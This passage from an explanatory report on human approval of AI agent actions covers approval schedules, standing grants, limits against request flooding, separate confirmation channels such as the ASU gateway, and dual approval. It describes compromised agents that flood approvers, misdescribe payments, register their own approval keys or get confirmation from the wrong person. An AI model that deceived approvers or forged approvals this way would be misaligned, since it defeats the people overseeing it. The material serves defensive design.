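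*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) is less favourable. It found that taking part in an assistant's planning and execution imposed a high cognitive load on people and lowered their confidence in their decisions. Their involvement didn't help them judge how far to trust the result, and in some tasks it made the plan worse. These findings support letting the clerk strike a payment off the list or refuse the whole list, but not expecting the clerk to redesign it.

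A compromise is to ask at a few points during the job. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) calculates where those points should be. In its model, each step has a known chance of being right, and one mistake makes every later step wrong. Each check takes a little time. If it reveals a mistake, the user looks back through the steps since the last check to find it, and the agent redoes everything from there. Fewer checks take less of the user's time but leave more steps to search and redo after a mistake. A program works backwards from the last step to find the schedule with the lowest expected time.

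In one example, the five steps have success rates of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%, and every check, search and repeat takes one unit of time. Once the user has verified step 1, it is best to check after steps 2, 3 and 5. The agent does step 4 unchecked because steps 4 and 5 are both fairly reliable.

Zhou and colleagues then tested such schedules with 48 people who supervised simulated agents in online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Compared with a single check at the end, the schedules cut completion time by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. The study provides little evidence on whether plan approval beats step-by-step approval, since its baseline was one final check. The model also measures losses only in time, so it assumes that the agent can redo any step. It would treat a €50,000 payment to a stranger as a few lost minutes, so a company should place checks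 before irreversible steps regardless of the schedule.

### Standing grants and their conditions

An approver who creates a standing grant sees a normal request with an extra option, such as "allow similar". According to AWS, the person uses their judgement when creating the grant instead of at each action. The company loses a fresh review of each later action, when circumstances may have changed.

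AWS considers grants useful for routine operations, under these conditions:

- Each grant covers a specific command, parameter shape or resource.
- Higher-risk operations are ineligible, or a person must confirm them again at set intervals.
- The company can audit every grant and revoke it.
- Nobody issues a wildcard grant, which approves all future operations of one type without limiting their parameters.

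*Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, shows how OpenCode narrows its "always allow" button. OpenCode keeps a dictionary of about 130 entries that records how many words identify a command. If a developer always allows "git commit", which saves changes to a project's history, the permission covers any command that starts with "git commit", but not other git commands. This meets AWS's condition that a permission name a specific command, although the rest of the line is unrestricted. That is reasonable for saving changes, but a permission for "pay" followed by anything would be what AWS warns against.

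ASU's grants are much narrower. In Kodathala and colleagues' design, the gateway builds each grant from the action the user has just approved. The amount can vary up to a cap and free text up to a length limit, but every other argument stays fixed, including recipients, accounts, file paths and web addresses. Each grant applies to one tool in one session and has a maximum number of uses, a total limit and an expiry time.

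Suppose the invoice company wants a longer grant that would let the agent pay the paper supplier up to €9,000 a month for six months, always to the account on file. With the earlier figures, asking about a €9,000 payment saves 0.001 × €9,000 × 0.6 = €5.40 on average and costs €2, so at first the company should keep asking. But because the grant fixes the account, the agent can't send the money to a stranger, though it could still make errors such as paying a duplicate invoice. The grant becomes worthwhile once the chance of a wrong payment falls below 2 ÷ (9,000 × 0.6), or about one in 2,700.

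Kodathala and colleagues tested grants against a compromised agent that tried to use a grant for status emails to email a new recipient. They simulated the approvers and ran 20 trials for each result.

| Simulated approver | Attack success without grants | Attack success with grants |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the main fields, but can miss a small change | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Approves 30% of requests without reading | 0.30 | 0.70 |

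Without grants, the altered email reaches the approver as an ordinary request. The attentive approver has an assumed 0.2 probability of missing a changed name in an email address, which explains the first figure. With a grant in place, the gateway compares the new recipient with the approved one and detects even a one-letter change.

The careless approver does worse with grants because approving a grant unread also approves its later uses, whereas without grants one careless click lets through only one email. Restricting a grant to a fixed recipient can't help if the approver accepted the wrong grant, since the gateway enforces whatever the person approved. The exact rates depend on the assumed error rates and the small number of trials, but real approvers would have the same problem. A company should therefore assign a grant to a tier by the total it allows. The paper supplier's grant covers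 up to €54,000, so approving it should take at least as much care as approving a bank change, and it shouldn't be a tick box beside "Approve".

Grants also don't help when work doesn't repeat. They made no difference in one simulation of approval fatigue, because none of its tasks involved the same kind of action twice.

Yan studied standing rules set by ordinary users. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the task. One group reviewed every action. Another first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9. But the rules group blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the actions that went beyond the task, and its time saving was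 too small to be reliable.

The rules rarely decided anything because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140. Of the 148 excessive actions that ran in this group, a person had approved 133 at the prompt. Rules blocked 31 of the 46 excessive actions they decided, while people refused only 66 of the 199 they were prompted about. The comparison is rough because participants chose which categories to settle by rule, and Yan can't explain why the rules group approved more at the prompt. The day was also scripted, with no real money at stake.

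The categories were probably too broad. "Allow spending" would count as a wildcard grant under AWS's conditions, while "never" would have blocked the airport ride the user had asked for. Yan suggests that after repeated approvals for one recipient, the interface should offer a rule for that recipient alone and keep asking about new recipients. This rule is close to ASU's fixed recipient, but the interface would offer it after the user has read several such requests.

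### Limits on the number of requests

ASU's default policy turns the frequency thresholds that OWASP recommends into specific limits:

- one pending request per session, with identical retries merged into it;
- six calls per minute per session;
- three pending requests per user across all sessions;
- a lockout after three refusals.

Each limit covers a gap in the others. Merging helps when an honest agent repeats a request after an error, but it doesn't stop a stream of slightly different requests. The per-user cap still applies when an agent opens several sessions, and the lockout stops a flood of requests once the approver starts refusing them. Six calls a minute would hardly slow the invoice company, whose 400 daily actions would take about 67 minutes at that rate.

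A short calculation shows why the number matters. Let *q* be the chance that the approver mistakenly allows one harmful request, and *k* the number of such requests. If each decision is independent, the approver refuses all of them with probability (1 − *q*)^*k*, so the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

| Chance of error per request (*q*) | 1 request | 3 requests | 20 requests | 30 requests |
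|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.999 |

An approver who correctly refuses 95% of bad requests has a 64% chance of approving at least one in a flood of 20, but a lockout after three refusals reduces that chance to 14%. Fatigue widens the gap. If the approver's error rate starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point with each request, the chance of approving at least one rises from 64% to 96% for 20 requests, but only from 14% to 17% for three.

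In ASU's simulation, a compromised agent could make up to 30 different harmful requests in one session, and the simulated approver was the type who reads the main fields but misses some changes. Flooding always succeeded with the limits off and succeeded 45% to 60% of the time with them on, depending on the policy. The formula gives similar results if *q*, the chance of wrongly approving a single request, is 0.2. The chance of at least one mistake is then 99.9% for 30 requests and 49% for three. Limits reduce *k*, the number of requests, but even one request leaves a 20% chance of a mistake. Lowering that chance depends on what the approver sees and how carefully they read it.

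Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, reaches a compatible conclusion by modelling a reviewer's attention as a budget that every question draws on. In the model, asking too often can reduce safety, and software that decides when to ask must limit its own requests to resist flooding. Turan describes these as modelling results that motivate a study with people, and Kodathala and colleagues did not use human approvers either.

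Caps can also delay legitimate work. With one pending request per session, an unanswered minor request blocks everything behind it. If the paper supplier offers 2% off for payment by noon, a request blocked past then costs the company €168 on the €8,400 invoice. A lockout is more disruptive, because a hijacked agent that is refused three times also stops the day's legitimate payments. The company can reduce the harm by letting higher-tier requests go ahead of lower-tier ones and by keeping a way for the clerk to pay directly through the bank. However, one request must not replace another while the clerk is reading, and ASU's approval page never rebuilds a request that is already on screen. Losing €168 now and then still costs much less than one €50,000 payment to a stranger.

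### What sign-in apps changed

Sign-in systems had the same problem earlier. Many companies ask employees to confirm a login by tapping a notification on their phone. An attacker who has a password can trigger these notifications repeatedly until the employee taps "approve". Kodathala and colleagues treat an agent flooding a user with confirmation requests as the equivalent of this attack.

Providers responded by replacing the single tap with number matching, which Microsoft's Authenticator app now requires for such notifications. The login screen shows a short number that the employee has to type into the phone. Employees who didn't start the login don't see the number, so they can't approve it by reflex.

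Number matching would help less with agents. A fraudulent login starts on the attacker's screen, but a hijacked agent's request comes from the same agent that the clerk is using, so the clerk would see the number and could type it in. The extra effort might still interrupt a habit of tapping "approve". Making the clerk type a detail of the action would be more useful, such as the last four digits of the supplier's account, copied from a signed contract. The clerk would discover a mismatch while typing. This takes longer than a tap, so the company should reserve it for rare requests such as bank changes. Kodathala and colleagues didn't test a step like this, so its effect on *q* is a guess.

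## The case for confirming on a channel the agent cannot reach

Making the clerk copy an account number from a contract protects the company only if the agent can't type the number itself. Likewise, an approval request protects the company only if the agent can't answer it. Suppose the clerk works with the invoice agent in a chat window, and the agent writes "Pay the paper supplier €8,400? Reply yes to continue." A "yes" in that chat is not a second check, because whoever controls the agent controls the question and perhaps the answer too. The agent can write to the same conversation, and an outsider may be able to join it.

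Kodathala and colleagues take two examples from *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week study in which researchers tried to mislead working agents. In one, an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset, but both confirmations came from the person who had requested the reset, who wasn't the agent's owner. In the other, two agents rightly distrusted a manipulative email, then checked with their owner by messaging an account that the attacker might have taken over. In both cases, the agents asked for confirmation on a channel that gave them no evidence about who was answering.

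Auth0's *Why Your AI Agents Need an Identity Layer* (2026), from a company that sells login services, recommends never letting a user grant permission in the agent's chat. A button can be safer than a chat reply, because the program around the model draws it and the model can't press it. How much safer depends on the agent's tools. Kodathala and colleagues assume that a hijacked agent may control its tools, the program that runs it and the computer underneath. That assumption is realistic for an agent that has a command line on the clerk's computer and could alter the program that draws the button. It is stricter than necessary for an agent that can only read mail and propose payments. The clerk's company should therefore list everything its agent can access before deciding which channel counts as separate.

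### The two-part test

Kodathala and colleagues propose that an approval protects an action only if it meets two conditions. Independence means that someone who compromises the agent still can't produce the approval, and effect binding means that the approval names exactly the action that runs.

The idea of independence comes from sign-in security. A password and a code from a phone are two factors because a thief who steals the password still lacks the phone. If the user types both into the same fake login page, the attacker gets both, and the second factor adds no protection. A strong credential stored on the agent's own computer has the same weakness.

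If the clerk approves "the agent's current session", for example, the approval lacks effect binding because it is as valid for a change of bank details as for the €8,400 payment. The table applies the test to common designs, most of which Kodathala and colleagues built as variants of one gateway.

| Approval | Can a hijacked agent produce it? | Does it name exactly what runs? |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" in the agent's chat | Yes | No |
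| One-time code that the clerk types into the chat | No, but the agent can use the code for another action | No |
| Tap on a phone that approves a whole session | No | No |
| Tap on a phone, under text that the agent wrote | No | The gateway runs only the approved call, but the clerk has read the agent's description of it |
| Trusted display on the clerk's computer | Only if it can take over that computer | Yes |
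| Trusted display on the clerk's phone, with a signature | No | Yes |

Many toolkits for building agents fail on effect binding by default. Kodathala and colleagues could measure it in eight approval mechanisms, three of which ran only what the approver had allowed. A fourth blocked changes made through its normal interface, but not changes made by someone who could write to its saved sessions. In the other four, someone or something other than the approver could change the action between approval and execution. These results are for the documented defaults, and a careful developer can close several of the gaps.

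A request can pass both parts of the test and still be harmful. "Change this supplier's account from the one ending 1234 to the one ending 9876" may accurately describe a fraudulent change. The test ensures that the clerk's decision determines what happens, but the clerk can still decide wrongly.

### Trusted paths and linked payment codes

Operating system designers faced the independence problem long before agent designers did. A malicious program can draw a perfect copy of a login window, so designers needed a trusted path, a route between the person and the system that no ordinary program could imitate. On some versions of Windows, for example, the user presses Ctrl+Alt+Delete before logging in. Ordinary programs can't intercept that combination, so the window that follows is the real one.

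*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) connects this history to hardware wallets, small devices that hold the keys to a person's cryptocurrency. A wallet has its own screen and shows the payment it is about to sign, so an infected computer can't misrepresent the payment. Security engineers call this principle "what you see is what you sign".

European payment law supplies the other half of the test. The 2018 standards that exempt some small payments from strong checks, Regulation 2018/389, also set a rule for the remaining remote payments, known as dynamic linking. Kodathala and colleagues describe its three requirements:

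- The payer sees the amount and the payee while authenticating.
- The authentication code is linked to that amount and that payee.
- Any change to either one makes the code invalid.

Suppose the clerk's bank issues a code tied to a payment of €8,400 to the paper supplier. If malicious software changes the amount to €84,000 or replaces the payee, the bank rejects the code. An ordinary one-time code isn't tied to the amount or payee, so it would also confirm the altered payment.

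The rule needs two changes before it fits agents. It names only two fields, which is nearly enough for a bank transfer but not for an email, where an attachment or a hidden extra recipient can cause the harm. It was also developed around people who enter their own payments. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) points out that payment confirmations of this kind assume that the user deals directly with a trusted program. A clerk who types a payment into the bank's website already knows the payee and the amount. When an agent prepares the payment, the approval screen may be the only place where the clerk sees either, so a misleading screen does more damage.

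### How ASU handles one payment

ASU, the gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built, applies the linking rule to every argument of every tool call. The clerk first registers a phone with the gateway. The €8,400 payment then goes through eight steps.

1. The agent sends the call to the gateway, with an explanation if it wants to add one. The agent holds only a session token, which identifies it to the gateway. The credentials for making payments stay on the gateway.

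2. The gateway rewrites the call as a record in a standard form. Each tool has a fixed list of arguments, and the gateway refuses a call that contains an unlisted one. A call may have at most one amount and one currency. The gateway also puts email addresses and file paths into a single spelling, and adds who is asking, in which session and when the request expires. It leaves the agent's explanation out of the record.

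3. The gateway computes a hash of the record. A hash function turns text of any length into a short string of fixed length, and nobody has a practical way to find two texts that give the same string with the function ASU uses, SHA-256. Changing €8,400 to €8,401 produces a completely different hash.

4. The gateway's policy decides whether to allow the call, refuse it or ask. If the policy is to ask, the gateway stores the record and gives the agent an identifier for the pending approval. The agent receives no screen text and no code.

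5. The clerk opens the approval page on the phone. The page comes straight from the gateway, which builds it from the stored record.

6. The clerk approves with a passkey, which is a pair of matching keys. The private key stays on the phone, and the gateway has the public key. The phone signs only after the clerk unlocks the key, for example with a fingerprint. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but only the phone can create it.

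7. The gateway checks the signature against the clerk's public key and keeps it as a receipt.

8. The agent sends the identifier back. The gateway marks the approval as used and executes the stored record. If the agent also sends arguments that differ from the record, the gateway refuses and nothing runs.

The phone doesn't sign the record's hash alone. Leaving out a fixed label, it signs

*c* = H(*h*, *i*, *n*, *g*)

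where H is the hash function, *h* is the hash of the record, *i* is the approval's identifier, *n* is a number that the gateway generates for this approval only, and *g* is the hash of a standing grant, if the clerk ticks that option. A different payment changes *h*, so the signature no longer matches. An old signature fails too, because *i* and *n* belong to a different request. Including *g* prevents the agent from turning approval of one payment into approval of a series.

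An approval should expire so that, if the clerk approves the payment at nine and the supplier reports at eleven that criminals have taken over its account, the agent can't use the approval that afternoon. It should also work only once, because an honest agent that loses its connection and tries again might otherwise pay the supplier twice. Five of the toolkit mechanisms that Kodathala and colleagues audited could run an approved action twice if the program returned to an earlier saved state, because the approval had no number or expiry of its own.

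The approval page needs rules as well, since the agent chooses the arguments shown there. ASU puts every recipient in the title, so the agent can't hide an extra one further down. It shows the agent's names for arguments in a separate section, so that reviewers don't mistake them for the gateway's own labels. It makes invisible characters visible, shortens long values behind an "expand" control and flags commands that contain embedded code. It also collapses the agent's explanation under a label that marks it as untrusted. This is one way to reconcile OWASP's advice to give reviewers AI-written explanations with its advice to exclude them, because reviewers can still read the explanation but the phone doesn't sign it.

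All of this depends on the gateway being the only route to the bank. If the company's bank password is in the mailbox the agent reads, the agent could pay without asking. Kodathala and colleagues explicitly exclude actions that bypass the gateway and cases where the phone is compromised. A company whose agent can operate the clerk's phone would therefore have to put the approval somewhere else.

### What the proofs assume

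Kodathala and colleagues checked the design with Tamarin, a program that takes a model of a security protocol and tries either to prove that a property holds for any number of sessions or to find an attack that breaks it. In their model, the agent is the attacker. It chooses every call and every explanation, sees every signature and everything the gateway returns, and can send the gateway any message.

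Tamarin proved that an action runs only if a person has already approved that exact action, and that each approval causes at most one execution. It also proved that an outsider who has only the clerk's public key can confirm which action the clerk's phone signed. The results also include the expected attacks on weaker designs. For example, when the agent writes the approval text, the phone still signs the real action, but the person has agreed to a different one.

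The main guarantee rests on three assumptions. Kodathala and colleagues removed each in turn, and Tamarin found an attack every time.

The approver has to base the decision on the trusted part of the screen. In Tamarin's counterexample, the agent describes a request as a payment of 5 to a friend, but the call pays 500 to an attacker, and the person relies on the agent's description. The signature is still valid and covers the payment of 500. So if the €8,400 goes to the wrong place, the company can use the receipt to prove that the clerk's phone signed the payment, but not that the clerk understood it.

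Only the phone's owner may register the first passkey for an account. Otherwise a hijacked agent could register its own key for a clerk who hasn't enrolled yet, approve its own calls and pass every later check. ASU prevents this with a one-time link that reaches the clerk by another route. The company should be equally careful when a clerk replaces a lost phone, because a lax process would give the agent another chance to register its own key.

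A phone that signs with a passkey doesn't display what the signed value stands for, so the clerk has to trust the web page that asks for the signature. That page could show one action and have the phone sign another. The agent can't cause this mismatch in ASU, because the gateway serves the page and refuses the agent's token there, but someone who controlled the gateway's web server could. ASU therefore moves the clerk's trust from the agent to the gateway, which is an improvement only if the company protects the gateway better than it can protect a model that reads strangers' emails.

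The single-use guarantee holds without any of the three assumptions, and the link between the signature and the executed action needs only safe registration. The proofs concern a model of the protocol, so a programming error in the gateway could still break the protocol in practice. The model also leaves out free text that a standing grant allows to vary, and it can't show whether people read the page.

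### Other designs

Other groups have specified or built approval channels with similar aims.

- Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) is an OpenID Foundation standard that lets an application ask for a user's approval on a separate device. Auth0's *Asynchronous authorization* describes a version for agents, in which a request can carry structured details such as a payee and an amount.
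- AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the specification of Google's payment standard, uses signed mandates to show a merchant and a payment provider that an agent may make a purchase.
- Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit includes an action-bound approval protocol, which Kodathala and colleagues tested.
- The Model Context Protocol (2025) is a standard for connecting AI applications to servers that provide tools. Its URL mode lets a server send the user to a web page for sensitive steps.
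- SUDP, short for Secret-Use Delegation Protocol, has a separate program, the custodian, hold the agent's passwords and keys and use them only for operations that the user has signed.
- The Verifiable Action Card is an approval screen for agents that operate a web browser.

| Design | Who writes the text shown | Where the answer travels | What the approver signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASU | The gateway, from the stored call | Phone to gateway | A hash that covers the whole action |
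| CIBA, as sold by Auth0 | The requesting application supplies it, and the phone app or browser displays it | Phone to Auth0, which gives the application an access token | Nothing |
| AP2 | The agent assembles the contents, and a trusted screen displays them | Through the agent to the merchant and payment provider | Mandates that contain a hash of the merchant's signed order |
| Microsoft's action-bound approval | The company that installs it decides | The company that installs it decides | Nothing, but the toolkit compares hashes before running the action |
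| Model Context Protocol, URL mode | The server, on a web page | Browser to web page | Nothing that the protocol requires |
| SUDP | The user's own trusted program, from the proposed operation | Phone to custodian, directly or through a sealed relay | A hash of the operation and a one-time token |
| Verifiable Action Card | The browser, from the form it is about to send | Inside the browser | Nothing, but the browser checks the main fields again on sending |

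CIBA gives good independence, because a hijacked agent can't press "approve" on the clerk's phone. Effect binding depends on the developer. According to Auth0's *User Authorization with CIBA*, Auth0 checks only that the details are of a permitted type, and the service that receives the request must check their content. A company therefore needs ordinary code that copies the details from the tool call, and a payment service that compares each payment with the details the user approved. The sample code in Auth0's *Secure “Human in the Loop” Interactions for AI Agents* handles the copying sensibly by inserting a value from the call into a fixed sentence. But the structured details are optional, and a developer could also let the model write the sentence. The clerk would then be approving the agent's description of the payment, which may not match the payment itself.

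Auth0 can send confirmation requests by email, but it recommends phone notifications because email is more open to phishing. The invoice company's agent also reads the accounts mailbox, so if a request went there, only the login behind the emailed link would stop the agent from answering it.

The Model Context Protocol's URL mode has a narrower purpose. The protocol's *URL Mode Elicitation for Secure Out-of-Band Interactions* introduced this browser route for collecting sensitive information and obtaining a third party's authorization. In form mode, the server's question appears in the user's AI application, and the reply goes back through it. Kodathala and colleagues found that the standard Python software passed the server's text to the application unchanged. Payments of 10 to one account and 10,000 to another produced identical requests, and both went through after the user accepted. The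 Model Context Protocol (2026) keeps both modes, and a server may use only those that the application has declared it supports.

Agent Client Protocol, a related standard, adapts its rules for opening such pages from the Model Context Protocol. The application must show the full address, wait for the user's consent, and open the page where no language model can read it or see what the user types. Under the Agent Client Protocol, clicking "accept" explicitly means only that the user agrees to open the link. A payment tool that treated this click as approval would pay before the clerk had seen the amount. The page has to show the exact payment, record the answer and pass it to the server. URL mode leaves that work to whoever builds the page.

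Approval methods vary widely even within Microsoft's toolkit. Its action-bound protocol hashes the whole action, accepts each approval only once, refuses when anything is missing and doesn't count a model's output as a person's approval. When Kodathala and colleagues changed an action after approval, the toolkit refused to run it. But the toolkit's tutorial, *Human-in-the-Loop Approval Workflows*, teaches a simpler method that sends a message to a chat service such as Slack. The sample message gives the rule, the kind of action, the agent and the permitted approvers, but omits the amount and the account, so an approver who saw only that message would know little about the transfer. By default, the tutorial's method refuses any request that nobody answers within five minutes, which is sound.

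AP2 and SUDP show that an agent can safely carry the user's answer as long as it can't forge or alter it. In AP2, the agent passes the signed mandates to the payment provider and the merchant. The merchant has already signed the order, and the mandate contains a hash of it, so if the agent changed the price, the merchant would notice when comparing the two. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, which applies the mandates within a wider shopping protocol, adds a fixed way of writing the data so both sides compute the hash from the same text. A plain "yes" has no such protection, so it must never pass through the agent.

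AP2 requires a trusted screen that involves no language model, but Kodathala and colleagues found that AP2's sample card identifies the payee by a name the merchant chooses, while the signature covers the merchant's identifier. Two merchants can therefore look the same to the user. The invoice company could fix this by showing the supplier's name from its own records.

When the user has signed only a mandate that sets limits, such as a budget, the agent signs the final order with its own key. The specification forbids the agent to present the mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected. A hijacked agent would ignore that rule, so the record of past payments needed to enforce a budget should also show which mandates the agent has already used.

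SUDP addresses a different risk: an agent holding a reusable password can do damage long after the attack that hijacked it. In Yu and colleagues' design, the custodian stores the secret encrypted. When the clerk approves, the phone produces a signature and a key that the custodian needs to decrypt the secret, so an attacker who copied the custodian's stored files would still need the clerk's phone. ASU has no equivalent, because its gateway holds working credentials that someone who took over the gateway could use without the clerk's approval. SUDP also lets one signature cover an ordered list of operations, which would suit the 40 month-end payments. The clerk's program would have to show all 40 lines as one decision, and the custodian would check each line.

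This extra protection requires the user to approve every use of a secret, so the company would have to sign standing grants for the 360 daily reads. The user's own program must also display the operation completely and in the same way every time, which Yu and colleagues treat as the responsibility of whoever installs SUDP. Their proofs depend on this, much as ASU's depend on an honest page. They prove six of seven security properties. The seventh, protecting the secret in the custodian's memory during use, requires special hardware.

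The Verifiable Action Card doesn't use a separate device. Irshad and colleagues assume that the web page is hostile and may be influencing the model, but that the browser and operating system can be trusted. Before the agent submits a form, the browser reads the recipient, amount and destination site from the form itself and displays them in its own window frame, which web pages can't alter. "Deny" is the default choice. When the form is submitted, the browser compares those fields with the approved ones and stops the submission if they differ. This comparison is narrower than ASU's, which covers every argument.

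The card also shows whether the user's instruction mentioned the recipient and the amount, which none of the other designs does. If the user asks the agent to email Sarah and the form contains an address at an unfamiliar company, the card flags it. This helps establish whether an exactly described action is the one the person wanted, which the two-part test leaves open. This check would work badly for the invoice company, because the clerk's instruction, "pay the invoices due today", names no supplier or amount, so every payment would carry a warning. Comparing each payment with the company's list of known suppliers would be more useful there.

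A confirmation card on the same computer as the agent is enough against a hostile web page, but not against an agent that can take over the computer, and it leaves no signature for an auditor to check. Kodathala and colleagues argue for confirming on a phone for the same reasons, although the phone added no measurable benefit in their own experiments.

Standards work on approval receipts began appearing in 2026. IETF's *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026) is an Internet-Draft, which is a working proposal, not a finished standard. It defines a receipt showing that an authorized person approved one specific action exactly once, which another organisation can check without contacting the system that issued it. The August IETF draft describes the approval as a signature that requires the person to verify their identity on the device. The receipt would supplement CIBA, which doesn't produce a signature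 over the action. The receipt could help the invoice company if a supplier disputed who had authorised a change of account.

The July draft also forbids the initiator of an action from approving it. If the initiator includes the person who gave the agent its task, a clerk who told the agent to change a supplier's account would need a colleague to approve the change.

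## The case for a second approver on irreversible actions

Under dual approval, for example, a clerk needs a colleague to approve a change of bank details. Banks use a version called maker and checker, in which one employee enters a payment and another releases it. Armed forces use two-person control to stop anyone from handling a nuclear weapon alone. Many software companies require someone other than the author to review a change before it enters the main program.

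The US standards agency, NIST, includes dual authorization in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. The main entry, reprinted in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, requires two authorized people to approve whichever commands or actions the organization selects. It is aimed at insider threats and includes a suggestion to rotate the duty to make collusion harder. Under a related control for system changes, reprinted in *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change*, both people should have the skill to judge whether the change is correct. UpGuard's *AC-5* describes separation of duties, a related rule that no one person can both initiate and approve a sensitive transaction.

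Adding an agent to a process can remove the second person without anyone deciding to. Before the invoice company had an agent, the clerk entered a supplier's new account number and the finance manager released the change, so two people looked at it. If the agent now prepares the change and the clerk approves it, only one person looks at it.

The argument for restoring the second person is that anyone can be tired, deceived or dishonest, and one such person shouldn't be able to cause a loss that nobody can undo. Once money has gone to a stranger's account, for example, a colleague's check comes too late. A second approver with a separate phone also protects against an attacker who has taken over the clerk's phone, a case that ASU's design excludes.

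### What Amazon changed

Amazon confirmed that it added a second reviewer after a December 2025 incident in which an engineer was using Kiro, its AI coding agent. The incident interrupted AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending. The Decoder relays a *Financial Times* report that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineer using them, and that engineers in two incidents made changes without the approval from a second person that AWS would normally require.

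Amazon blames a misconfigured role, not AI, and calls the claim of a second AWS incident entirely false. But its new safeguards include "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to the live systems that customers use. The Stack points out that AWS did not say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent.

In March 2026, after outages on Amazon's shopping site, the *Financial Times* reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes (Rogelberg, 2026, *'Proceed with caution'*). Amazon says it introduced no such requirement. According to internal documents obtained by CNBC, a senior vice president promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). That phrase could describe many measures besides a second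 approver.

According to Amazon, only one of the March incidents involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. A colleague who checked the advice against the same wiki would probably have agreed with it.

### How much a second approver adds

The earlier calculations were based on one approver catching 60% of bad requests and missing 40%. If the clerk and the manager decide independently, a bad request gets through only when both miss it, which happens in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of cases.

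Now suppose the manager simply follows the clerk half the time. The clerk misses a bad request with probability 0.4. The manager then misses it too, either by following the clerk (0.5) or by judging it separately and getting it wrong (0.5 × 0.4). Together they miss

0.4 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 28%

More generally, if each approver misses a share *m* of bad requests and the manager follows the clerk in a share *f* of cases, the pair misses a share *m* × (*f* + (1 − *f*) × *m*). The table applies this to the bank change, which has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong and would lose €50,000 if it is.

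| How often the manager follows the clerk | Bad requests that get through | Expected loss per bank change |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 16% | €8 |
| One time in four | 22% | €11 |
| Half the time | 28% | €14 |
| Three times in four | 34% | €17 |
| Always | 40% | €20 |

With the clerk alone, the expected loss is also €20, so a manager who always follows the clerk adds only the cost of the manager's time. The second request is worth its cost *a* when

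*p* × *L* × *m* × (1 − *m*) × (1 − *f*) > *a*

For the bank change, the left side is €12 if the manager is fully independent and €6 if the manager follows half the time, both well above the €2 cost of a request. For the €8,400 payment to the paper supplier, the figures are €2.02 and €1.01, so a second approver barely pays for itself at best. Under these assumptions, the company should keep dual approval for bank changes and for payments above roughly €17,000.

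The formula assumes every miss is a lapse of attention, but some bad requests look right to any approver. Suppose 30% of them show no sign of fraud on the screen, and each approver misses one in seven of the others, so each still misses 40% overall. Two approvers who never see each other's answers would both miss 0.3 + 0.7 × (1/7)² ≈ 31%, which is worse than the pair in which the manager follows the clerk half the time. The 30% can fall only if at least one approver checks something other than the screen.

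### How independent double checks are in practice

The best measurements of *f* come from hospitals, where many policies require two nurses to check a drug before a patient receives it. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. Observers noted whether each check was independent or "primed", meaning that one nurse had shared information that could influence the other. A reviewer then compared each dose with the patient's records without knowing how the nurses had checked it.

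The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. The nurses did an independent check for 36 of these (1.0%), a primed check for 92.5%, and an incomplete check or none for the remaining 6.5%. Double-checking was not significantly associated with fewer errors in this group (odds ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). The data fit a sizeable benefit and a small harm about equally well. The study included too few independent checks to show whether independence would have helped.

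The result was better where a double check was optional. Nurses chose to double-check 416 of 1,577 such doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. They may have checked more carefully because they had a reason to check, but the doses they chose could also have differed from the rest in other ways.

Other research is similarly mixed. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review, found 13 studies and rated three as good quality. Of these, one linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and one reported only how often nurses complied. An older comparison described in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with two checkers and 2.98 with one. If each check took the 6.4 minutes that Westbrook and colleagues measured,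 preventing one error would take about 124 hours of checking. That much time is hard to justify for routine doses, which supports the conclusion from the arithmetic above that dual approval should be limited to rare actions with large losses.

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American patient-safety organisation, argues in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers* that the shortage of good studies is no reason to abandon independent checks, provided that hospitals use them judiciously. This is reasonable because most of the research tested a weaker practice than the one the policies describe.

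Several studies show how and why double-checking weakens in practice. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an ethnography of children's wards, found that nurses used primed checks to satisfy a rule requiring two signatures, and called the process "performative at best". One nurse saw no reason to repeat the whole check on a dose that hadn't changed for three shifts. In *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies and listed interruptions, high workload, having no second nurse available and a belief that the risk is low as reasons. They also noted that each checker may leave the responsibility to the other, and that junior nurses might hesitate to question a senior colleague's work. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation exercise, staff carried out a median of one of the seven items in the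 double check.

Comparing account numbers is easier than calculating a dose, so the invoice company's manager might do better than these nurses. But the conditions that led nurses to sign without checking would also exist in a finance department. A screen that reads "Approved by the clerk" primes the manager to agree.

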